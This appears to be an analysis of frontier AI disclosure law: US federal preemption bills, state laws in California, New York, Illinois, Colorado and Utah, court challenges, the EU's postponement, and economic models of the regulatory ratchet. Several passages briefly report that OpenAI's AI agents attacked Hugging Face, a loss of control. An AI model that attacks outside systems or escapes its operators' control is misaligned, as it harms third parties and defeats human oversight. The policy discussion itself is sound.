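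The July version was narrower than the June draft. AB 2013 would probably survive, because Section 9 covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. General laws that do not target AI developers would survive too, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI under those laws. But the sponsors dropped the three-year limit, which made the preemption permanent.

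In some respects, developers would have had to disclose more under the federal bill than under SB 53. Large developers would need an annual outside audit, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation could accrue daily. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

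The bill's timing was a more serious weakness. The preemption in Section 9 has no delayed start date, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange their first audit. If courts applied the preemption to existing state laws, there could be a year in which no US law required a developer to have a safety framework. A company could delete an important test during that year without publishing a reason.

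Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar objection in a statement from the group. He said the market for private verifiers under the bill would take years to set up, while states would lose their powers immediately. One of the bill's supporters, quoted by Capitol Releases, also wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready.

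The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce narrow some federal duties without another vote in Congress. The official could raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers. The official would have to aim for thresholds that capture the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk, and give at least 180 days' notice. There are good reasons to raise a threshold when computing becomes cheaper. But better algorithms can also make a smaller model dangerous, and the official could not lower the thresholds by regulation in response.

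### From ceiling to floor

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced Section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted at the end of November that she had not released the full text.

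A federal floor would make disclosure duties harder to withdraw. If Congress repealed the federal law, the stricter state laws would still apply, and if a state repealed its own law, the federal minimum would remain. Under the July version, developers would need to persuade only Congress. The old state laws might become enforceable again after a federal repeal, since preemption suspends a statute without repealing it, but states would not have enforced them for years.

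The July version let state attorneys general sue under the federal act, which gave states some protection if the federal government stopped enforcing it. But at least for the rules on independent verification, a state's case would have to wait if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, and a federal settlement could end it.

A federal floor requires somebody to decide which law is more protective. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents is clearly stricter than California's. It is harder to compare a state law that has a short deadline but a narrow definition of an incident with a federal law that has a long deadline but a broad definition. Unless Congress names someone to decide, developers and states will probably have to settle such questions in court.

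Trahan may also lose Republican support. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore says there will probably be openings for legislation, but that its scope and timing are uncertain.

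### The argument over one national standard

Obernolte and Trahan presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In a statement from his office, Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road". Another Republican sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, warned that fifty different state laws would make the United States fall behind China while doing little for consumers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*).

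At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued that states may define AI products differently, leaving companies unsure which rules apply to them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that inconsistent rules are hardest on smaller businesses, and that some might stop offering their services in states where compliance is too difficult.

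The association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects if businesses adopt AI faster. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

This estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws on subjects from chatbots to hiring, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of three similar laws on frontier safety. Those laws apply to a handful of companies, which can meet all three with one framework. Small businesses that only use AI models do not have to write one.

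A better argument for federal rules on catastrophic risk is that the harm would not stop at a state border. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who opposes broad preemption, said at the debate that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wanted states to keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. Under this division, the federal government would regulate the risks that SB 53 and its counterparts cover.

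Opponents doubt that Congress would write a strong standard and keep it up to date. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December debate. Carson told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the draft's preemption. They feared that technology companies would use it in court against state laws it was not meant to cover.

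Alan Butler, EPIC's director, accepted that federal law could bring consistency, but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Ordinary rules on conflicts between state and federal law could then settle direct contradictions. This answers most of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, although a developer could still face new state duties after building its compliance system around the federal ones.

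Some critics changed their position when the sponsors narrowed the preemption. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) listed the consumer group Public Knowledge among those that objected to the preemption in the June draft. The group later backed the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases. Such groups objected to how much state law the bill overrode and what it offered in return, rather than to a federal standard as such.

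### Replacement before a law takes effect

Most laws give companies some time to comply after the governor signs them, and opponents can use that time to get the law rewritten. Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 the state postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing it.

The original act covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it also required impact assessments and disclosures to consumers. The replacement relies mainly on notice. Broadband Breakfast quoted EPIC's complaint that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

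xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, but no court had ruled when Colorado replaced it. The original act was the only state law that Trump criticized by name in his December order. Federal pressure may have hastened the change, but it was not the only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the act in 2024, and the first postponement came months before Trump's order.

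A law is easier to weaken before it takes effect because few people would notice the loss. Companies have not yet paid to comply, and nobody yet relies on the documents the law would produce. New York also rewrote its RAISE Act before it took effect. In Illinois, the outside audit requirement is the part of the law most vulnerable to such a rewrite because the audits do not start until 2028.

### Blocking a bill before it passes

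The easiest way to avoid a disclosure duty is to stop a legislature from creating it. Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan from developers of popular chatbots that minors were likely to use, and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill then died in the Senate, while Keith wrote that Fiefia withdrew it. Both can be true, since sponsors often withdraw bills that have no chance of passing.

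The federal government had no power to stop Utah from passing the law, but it did not need any because Republicans controlled the state's legislature and had reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president. The public would also find it hard to follow how a bill was blocked this way, since a few leaders can kill it by not bringing it up, without the recorded vote that a repeal leaves.

Such pressure does not work everywhere. Schruers's association asked Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. The outcome in Utah may also change. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote, and plans to bring his bill back in the coming session.

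### Free speech and trade secrets in court

A single company can challenge a disclosure law in court without political support. It usually argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, which also protects the right to stay silent. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, courts are lenient when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test.

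The social media company X Corp. used this argument against AB 587, a 2022 California law. The law required large platforms to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. In these reports, platforms had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such posts.

X sued in September 2023, and a district judge refused to block the law that December. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California and other western states reversed that decision. It held that the reports on content categories would probably fail the stricter test because they forced a company to reveal its views on what counts as hate speech or disinformation. California settled in February 2025, about 17 months after X sued, and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law. The duty to publish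 terms of service remained in force.

A frontier developer could draw on the ruling to challenge SB 53, arguing that its own thresholds for catastrophic risk are opinions on a contested scientific question. The same appeals court strengthened this argument in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), when it found that another California law probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses report on how their services could harm children.

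California could reasonably answer that the court in both cases was concerned about the state influencing which posts and other content people could see. Safety frameworks mostly describe how a company tests and secures its product, which is closer to the factual information in *Zauderer*. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own thresholds. The state would have the most trouble defending the parts that require judgement, such as the reasons for changing a framework, and much less trouble defending the disclosure of release dates and test names. No court is known to have ruled on such a challenge.

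Companies can also argue that disclosure destroys their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to compensate companies for publishing them. But a company that hands over data knowing the government may publish it has a much weaker claim.

xAI combined both arguments against AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material. The company sued at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block it while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that the law would expose them. This was a preliminary ruling, and a company with more specific evidence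 might do better.

To prove that a disclosure would reveal a valuable secret, developers have to tell a judge quite precisely what the secret is, although courts can seal the evidence. SB 53 is harder to attack on trade-secret grounds than AB 2013 because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

A court ruling can remove a duty more permanently than repeal, override or delay. Colorado's legislature could restore its original AI Act next year, but California cannot restore AB 587's category reports by passing the same text again. It would have to write a different duty, which courts might also reject.

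### Delay by amendment in Europe

The European Union postponed part of its AI Act through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it then needed approval from the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states (at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the population). National Law Review reported that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

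These duties apply to AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit. Companies must document how a system works, explain it to the businesses that use it and register it in a public database. Their deadline was moved back 16 months to December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices was moved back a year to August 2028. The Commission argued that companies could not comply on time because the technical standards they needed were not ready.

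The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising products that a developer builds on its own model.

Developers gained some time outside these core duties. Companies with generative systems already on the market got a few extra months to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. A frontier developer that sells a hiring tool also benefits from the later deadline for high-risk systems.

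The model duties may have survived because they were already in force. Developers had written the documents and many had signed the Code of Practice, so a postponement would have saved them little. The high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, and neither had Colorado's when the state first postponed them. The new European dates are fixed in law, but companies have until December 2027 to ask for another delay or weaker duties.

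### The routes compared

| Route | Who has to agree | Time in the main case | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of an executive order | The president | One day | Trump ended federal reporting under Order 14110 |
| Executive action against state laws | The president can start it, but a court or state has to change the law | One year since Order 14365 | The order itself voided no state law |
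| Preemption by Congress | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber to overcome a veto | More than 18 months since the House passed the moratorium | Congress has overridden no state frontier law, and Trahan now proposes a floor |
| Replacement before taking effect | The state legislature and usually the governor | Two years from Colorado's original act to its replacement | Colorado's original duties never applied |
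| Blocking a bill | A few leaders in one chamber | Weeks | Utah's HB 286 died, but its sponsor plans to reintroduce it |
| Court challenge | One company and a majority of the judges | About 17 months for AB 587 | California gave up the category reports, while xAI failed to get an early block on AB 2013 |
| Delay by amendment in the EU | The Commission, the Parliament and a qualified majority of member states | About eight months | High-risk duties start 12 to 16 months later, and general-purpose model duties remain in force |

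## How disclosure demands grow, and how the prospect of growth deters disclosure

State disclosure duties on frontier developers have mostly grown since 2025, even though there are many ways to remove them. Writers on regulation call this kind of growth a regulatory ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for a company's strategic response, which is to disclose less voluntarily because it expects regulators to later require whatever it discloses now.

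### Why rules accumulate

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described the regulatory ratchet in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of American protective regulation. After an accident or scandal, legislators and agencies add a rule to prevent the next one. An official who later relaxes the rule may get the blame if something goes wrong, but few people blame an official for keeping a rule that does little good. If this is right, duties should tighten in steps after incidents and rarely loosen in quiet years. The theory would be wrong if legislatures removed duties about as often as they added them.

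Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government gains powers in wars and depressions and gives up only some of them afterwards. In 1933, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks under a law Congress had passed in 1917 for use against wartime enemies. Higgs's theory predicts that powers shrink after a crisis but stay above the level they would have reached without the crisis. A full return to the pre-crisis path would count against the theory, so researchers can test it only after a crisis ends.

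Political scientists have a third explanation, called policy feedback, in which a rule creates groups that benefit from it and defend it. US public pensions gave retired people a shared reason to organize, which made the pensions harder to cut. In AI, such groups could include auditors, compliance staff and researchers who use the published reports. Policy feedback would not explain a rule's survival if these groups stayed out of a fight over repeal, or if the rule's only defenders had wanted it before it existed.

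### From SB 1047 to SB 315

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, undergo outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

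Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that legislators in several states then put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability.

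The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, left the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing companies out of SB 53. Legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. SB 53 went further than SB 1047 in one respect, by including loss of control over a model among the catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement too, along with its whistleblower protections. Its drafters had tried to cover small models trained to imitate larger ones, out of concern about China's DeepSeek, but dropped that provision from the final text. Audits survived only in Illinois. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors there check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

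| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 | California's proposals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, and the state could order a shutdown |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, on a continuing basis |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, including some contractors | Yes, for certain employees | No | Yes | Extended to contractors and former employees |

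The 15-day deadline for SB 315 comes from CSIS, although other summaries of the law give 72 hours.

After the governor vetoed SB 1047, legislators' demands fell sharply and then began to grow again. CSIS concluded in mid-2026 that the strictest proposals had failed, while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. It also found that the shutdown requirement had lost support. By November, the same governor was recommending a shutdown requirement.

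### California after the Hugging Face attack

On 9 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for recognizing independent verification organizations. Legislators had introduced the bill in 2025, so the attack can at most have helped it become law. The attack more clearly influenced the executive order Newsom issued on 18 September. He had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to state law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the changes were to include a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the Hugging Face attack.

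The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards that developers now set for themselves, and independent evaluators would test models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model, and could limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input.

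Several of the proposals would expand disclosure. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode supporting the plan, Wiblin explains that developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, companies often don't have to report such incidents. Developers would also have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI models doing AI research. No state requires this now, and that last figure could be sensitive because it could show rivals how far a company has automated its own research.

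None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promising to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiblin noticed that Becerra welcomed the report without mentioning the limit on recursive self-improvement.

If California passed a law in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect at once with a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats have that majority, but Wiblin warns that needing so many votes would make it harder to pass the strongest rules. If the governor called a special session, a simple majority would be enough, and the law would take effect about three months after the session ended. By then the incidents may have faded from public attention, and companies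 could more easily bargain for weaker rules.

### A ratchet or a political swing?

The three state laws only partly fit the regulatory ratchet. No state has repealed a frontier disclosure duty already in force, and Illinois added audits to the template it took from California and New York. But legislatures have had little time to repeal these laws, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the other two have not taken effect. New York also weakened the RAISE Act after the governor had signed it.

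The three laws are also not independent tests of the theory. CSIS found that key state lawmakers coordinated with each other and that many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups helped draft rules in several places. One influential draft can therefore lead to several similar laws even if rules have no general tendency to grow.

California legislators loosened some of the state's other technology laws even in 2026. Mondaq reports that one new law, SB 690, ended people's right to sue under parts of a privacy statute that lawyers had been using against websites. Newsom also vetoed three AI and privacy bills, partly because he doubted they were workable or affordable. But legislators replaced the children's privacy law at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta* with a stricter one. None of this is evidence that the state would relax a law on catastrophic risk soon after a serious incident.

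The federal record is a stronger counterexample. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty on his first day in office and three days later signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. No lasting group had formed to defend the duty.

The administration did respond to new dangers, though. After Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the head of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order to ensure that such models were "proven safe" before release. By June the proposal had become a voluntary scheme. Higgs would expect some government powers to grow when officials see a crisis, but they grew much less than Hassett had suggested.

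Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits Trump's order against state AI laws with narrowing or reversing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order was at most part of the cause in Colorado, but these states show that disclosure duties did not grow nationwide. The growth happened in three large states with Democratic governors and legislatures. A political swing would produce the same pattern, with Democrats adding duties where they govern and Republicans removing or blocking them elsewhere.

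Evidence from the three states alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because none has changed party control since passing its law. Some conservatives support this kind of law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology. If a Republican governor kept the duties, or Democrats let them lapse after a few quiet years, that would be much better evidence than another law passed in California this winter.

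So far, the federal reversal and the weak bills of 2025 fit the view that disclosure demands rise and fall with politics better than the view that they only grow. Duties set by statute may still be harder to remove than Biden's executive order was.

### Who would defend the duties?

Some supporters of California's new recommendations stand to gain from them. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that AVERI, a non-profit working on audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Mandatory audits would increase demand for auditing work. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, also wanted immediate legislation. But these groups would probably have supported the proposals anyway, so their support is only weak evidence of policy feedback.

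The feedback could become much stronger once audits begin. Illinois's law gives the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. By 2028, some firms may earn much of their income from these audits, and they would lose it if Illinois repealed the requirement.

California's panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. Researchers who relied on CalCompute, including those with no interest in AI safety, would then lose funding if the state abolished audits.

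An audit industry that depends on a few developers might oppose repeal of the audit requirement while accepting easier tests. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so the companies keep working with them. The panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which would weaken this pressure.

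New rules also create opponents. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Politico's interview with OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, reported that a political network funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent well over $1 million against the House candidacy of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. Political groups backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races. Policy feedback therefore does not always favour keeping a rule, since the companies that must comply with it may be better organized than the people it protects.

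### How the prospect of a duty deters disclosure

Martin Weitzman modelled the strategic ratchet effect in a 1980 paper on the targets that planners set for managers. Suppose a manager earns a dollar for each unit of output above target, and the planner closes half the gap between target and output every year. An extra unit this year earns one dollar now but raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. If future output stays the same and the interest rate is 10%, the higher targets cost the manager about 83 cents in today's money, leaving about 17 cents as a reward for the extra work.

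Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole extended this idea in 1985. In their model, the planner has to learn how productive a firm is from the firm's results. A productive firm may imitate an unproductive one, because good results would lead the planner to set harder terms later. The firm would have no reason to hide its ability if the planner could bind itself in advance not to use what it learns, but the planner is tempted to use the information once it has it.

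A frontier developer may face the same problem when it publishes a new kind of test result. Legislators learn that the test is feasible and can then require it. If the company explains how it ran the test, they also learn roughly what it costs. Brookings describes disclosure under SB 53 as a way to create the information that future AI policy will need. This benefits the public, but a company that expects to dislike that policy has less reason to supply the information.

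Suppose publishing a report now would earn a developer 8 in goodwill and sales and cost it 6. With probability p, publication leads to a duty to publish a similar report in the next period, which would again cost 6. The developer values costs one period away at 0.9 of their full amount, and it gets no credit for obeying the law. The net value of publishing is

8 − 6 − (0.9 × 6 × p) = 2 − 5.4p.

At p = 0.25 the developer gains 0.65 by publishing. At p = 0.5 it would lose 0.7, so it does not publish, even though the report would be profitable today. The break-even probability is 2/5.4, or about 0.37. If the developer could have continued to publish voluntarily at a profit of 2 without the duty, the duty would make it 8 worse off in the next period rather than 6, and the break-even probability would fall to about 0.28.

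Here, p is the amount by which disclosure raises the chance of a duty. If that chance is 40% without publication and 65% with it, p is 0.25 and publishing is still worthwhile. If regulation looks certain whatever the company does, p is zero and the deterrent disappears. p is also small if several other developers already publish the same information. The strategic ratchet effect should therefore be strongest for the first company to disclose something new while legislators are undecided.

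Nobody has shown how often the prospect of growing demands stops AI companies from disclosing something. Outsiders can almost never tell when a company has decided not to write a report, and a company that held back for this reason would gain little by admitting it. Anthropic already knew that California was willing to turn common industry practice into law when it introduced its voluntary Risk Reports. The deterrent was evidently too weak to prevent that disclosure, though it might have influenced how much detail Anthropic included.

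### When a company wants the duty

The calculation changes if the duty also binds the developer's rivals. They then have to pay for tests and reports as well, and they can no longer gain an advantage by keeping quiet. Let B be what the developer gains in the next period because the duty applies to its rivals. The net value of publishing now is

2 − 0.9p(6 − B).

| Gain from binding rivals (B) | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
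|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | −0.7 | −3.4 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

When B is 4, the duty is still a burden, but never enough to deter publication. Once B exceeds 6, the last term changes sign and the developer wants the duty. It then gains more from publishing as a law becomes more likely, and it has a reason to lobby for one.

B is likely to be highest for a company that already does what the law would require, because the law adds little to its costs but more to its rivals'. This may explain why leading developers endorse laws modeled on their own practice. Anthropic supported SB 53 and proposed its own transparency framework to legislators in 2025. CSIS compared this framework with other proposals and found it surprising that only Anthropic's included no measures to protect model weights.

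A company that is sincerely worried about catastrophic risk would behave the same way. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because a careful company gains little by pausing if its rivals carry on, which is also a reason to support rules that bind everyone. B can then include greater safety as well as greater market share, and an endorsement alone does not show which of the two the company cares about. A company would reveal more by supporting a duty that burdened it more than its rivals, such as a duty to give a detailed account of its training data.

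### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI's position on state AI laws changed substantially in 18 months. In March 2025, it asked the federal government to override state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). In May 2026, it endorsed Illinois's SB 315. On the day Newsom signed SB 813, OpenAI announced its support for it and three other California bills, according to Forkast, which linked the decision to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had already supported Illinois's audits two months before the attack, so the attack cannot explain the whole change.

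Lehane gave Politico a simpler reason. He said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate, so the question was "what kind" of rules they would adopt. In the example above, this is the case where a company's cooperation adds little to the chance of a duty but can still affect its content. His strategy, which he called "reverse federalism", was for large states to pass matching laws until they formed a national standard. He modelled it on the industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which privacy advocates widely regarded as gifts to the companies because they gave people no right to sue.

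Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, said OpenAI had worked to weaken that law, its predecessor and New York's law. Calvin is a long-standing opponent of OpenAI, but Lehane also said the company had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one company had outsized influence. Calvin said he had expected OpenAI to oppose audits in Illinois and was pleasantly surprised that it didn't. His praise is more convincing than his criticism because it went against his expectations.

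OpenAI may also have hoped that a common standard would stop the rules from growing further. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane listed safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements. He warned that states adding more risked "policy creep", and said states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to the federal government. California's November recommendations go well beyond his list. They also reverse the direction of his strategy, because Newsom wants Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

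Developers' own proposals can also become demands within days. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for outside evaluators to be embedded in every frontier company. That month, Newsom issued an order asking his experts how to require this by law. The executives may have been glad, since they had wanted the practice to apply to every company. In November, Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar welcomed the progress on independent evaluation, but his published comment did not endorse the shutdown power or the limit on automated research.

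### Safe harbours and review dates

A legislature can reduce the strategic ratchet effect with a safe harbour, which gives a company that discloses in good faith some protection from penalties or lawsuits. If the safe harbour reduced the cost of the future duty from 6 to 4, the break-even probability in the example would rise from 0.37 to about 0.56, and the developer would publish even at p = 0.5.

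This protection takes away some of the public's ways to hold the company responsible. A broad safe harbour might have prevented California from using OpenAI's admissions in its complaint, but without one OpenAI may be less forthcoming next time. A narrower rule could protect a company from punishment for the report itself but still let the state sue over the underlying conduct if it found other evidence.

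A bill can also offer too much protection for too little disclosure. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed before it endorsed SB 315, would have required companies to have a public safety plan. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a "markedly weak approach to corporate liability" for catastrophes, and doubted that it would pass.

A legislature could delay new duties by setting a fixed review date. It might promise to leave its disclosure rules alone until, say, 2030, so that nothing a company published before then would lead to an immediate demand. In the example, putting off the possible duty by one more period raises the break-even probability only from 0.37 to 0.41. At p = 0.5, publication would be worthwhile only if the duty were at least four periods away. If a period is a year, that is a long time to leave rules on frontier AI unchanged.

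Companies might not believe the promise either. One legislature generally cannot stop the next from changing an ordinary statute, and Newsom ordered a review of California's safety laws less than nine months after SB 53 took effect. If a promised review date had prevented that review, the state would have had to wait before closing the gap in its definition of an incident. An exception for emergencies would avoid the delay, but companies would then expect legislators to use it after every serious incident, when new duties are most likely anyway.

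A sunset clause would give companies more certainty than a review date, because the duty would expire unless the legislature renewed it. It would also make the duty much easier to withdraw, because opponents could end it by preventing a renewal vote, without having to win the repeal vote that is normally required.

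## How long disclosure rules in other fields have lasted

Disclosure laws for AI developers are too new to show how long they will last, but similar laws in other fields are much older. US law has required listed companies to disclose their finances since the 1930s and unions to do so since 1959, and it has required chemical plants to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s. Some disclosure duties in other fields expanded for decades. Others stayed in force although hardly anyone read the disclosures, and a few ended soon after companies began to comply.

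### What keeps a disclosure duty alive

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) gives the best-known explanation for these differences. It starts from an observation by political scientist James Q. Wilson. A disclosure rule puts its costs on a small group of companies, which know what they stand to lose and often already have a trade association. The benefits go to millions of consumers, investors or residents, who each gain too little to have a strong reason to organize. Such rules usually pass after a scandal, when the companies are too unpopular to stop them. Once the public loses interest, the companies should be able to weaken the rule.

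Fung and colleagues call a disclosure rule sustainable if it improves over time, so that more people use the information, the information becomes more accurate or the rule covers more of the problem. They require improvement because companies find loopholes and markets change. They expect it only where organized groups press for it on users' behalf or some of the disclosing companies gain from it. A bank with a good record of lending in poor neighbourhoods, for example, may welcome published lending figures. The information also has to be simple, comparable and expressed in a measure that all sides accept.

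Of the six US cases, company accounts improved the most, though slowly. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over accounting standards in 1934, but until 1963 companies did not have to disclose which accounting policies they used. Reforms followed failures, such as the collapse of conglomerates' share prices in the late 1960s and the bankruptcy of Enron in 2001. Large investors, analysts and stock exchanges defended the rules between crises because their work depended on reliable accounts.

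The table covers four of the other cases. The last column brings them forward from 2002.

| Duty | Main users | State in 2002 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' home lending (1975) | Community groups, reporters and bank regulators | Much broader than at the start | Congress required more data in 2010, then exempted many small lenders from the additions in 2018 |
| Food labels (1990) | Some shoppers | Widely accepted, but restaurants were exempt | Restaurant chains have had to list calories since 2018 |
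| Union finances (1959) | Academics and business groups | Little change in 40 years | The Labor Department demanded much more detail from large unions in 2003 |
| Hospital errors (proposed in 1999) | None | Doctors and hospitals had blocked a federal duty | Congress set up voluntary, confidential reporting in 2005 |

The home lending disclosure law passed the Senate by only 47 votes to 45. Two years later Congress told regulators to consider how well a bank served its local area when it applied for a merger, so community groups could take the bank's lending figures to the regulator and ask it to refuse. Banks pledged $8.8 billion in agreements with communities from 1977 to 1991, and more than $1.09 trillion from 1992 to 2000. A wave of mergers explains part of that increase, but without mergers the groups would have had much less leverage.

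Union members had no comparable use for their unions' accounts. In 1997 the Labor Department answered about 8,000 requests for the accounts, although the law covered 13 million members. The government estimated in 2000 that a quarter of unions were behind with their reports. Fung and colleagues thought the disclosure duty was unlikely to improve, but within about a year the Labor Department was making large unions itemize their spending. The demand came from a Republican administration on poor terms with the unions, with little involvement from members.

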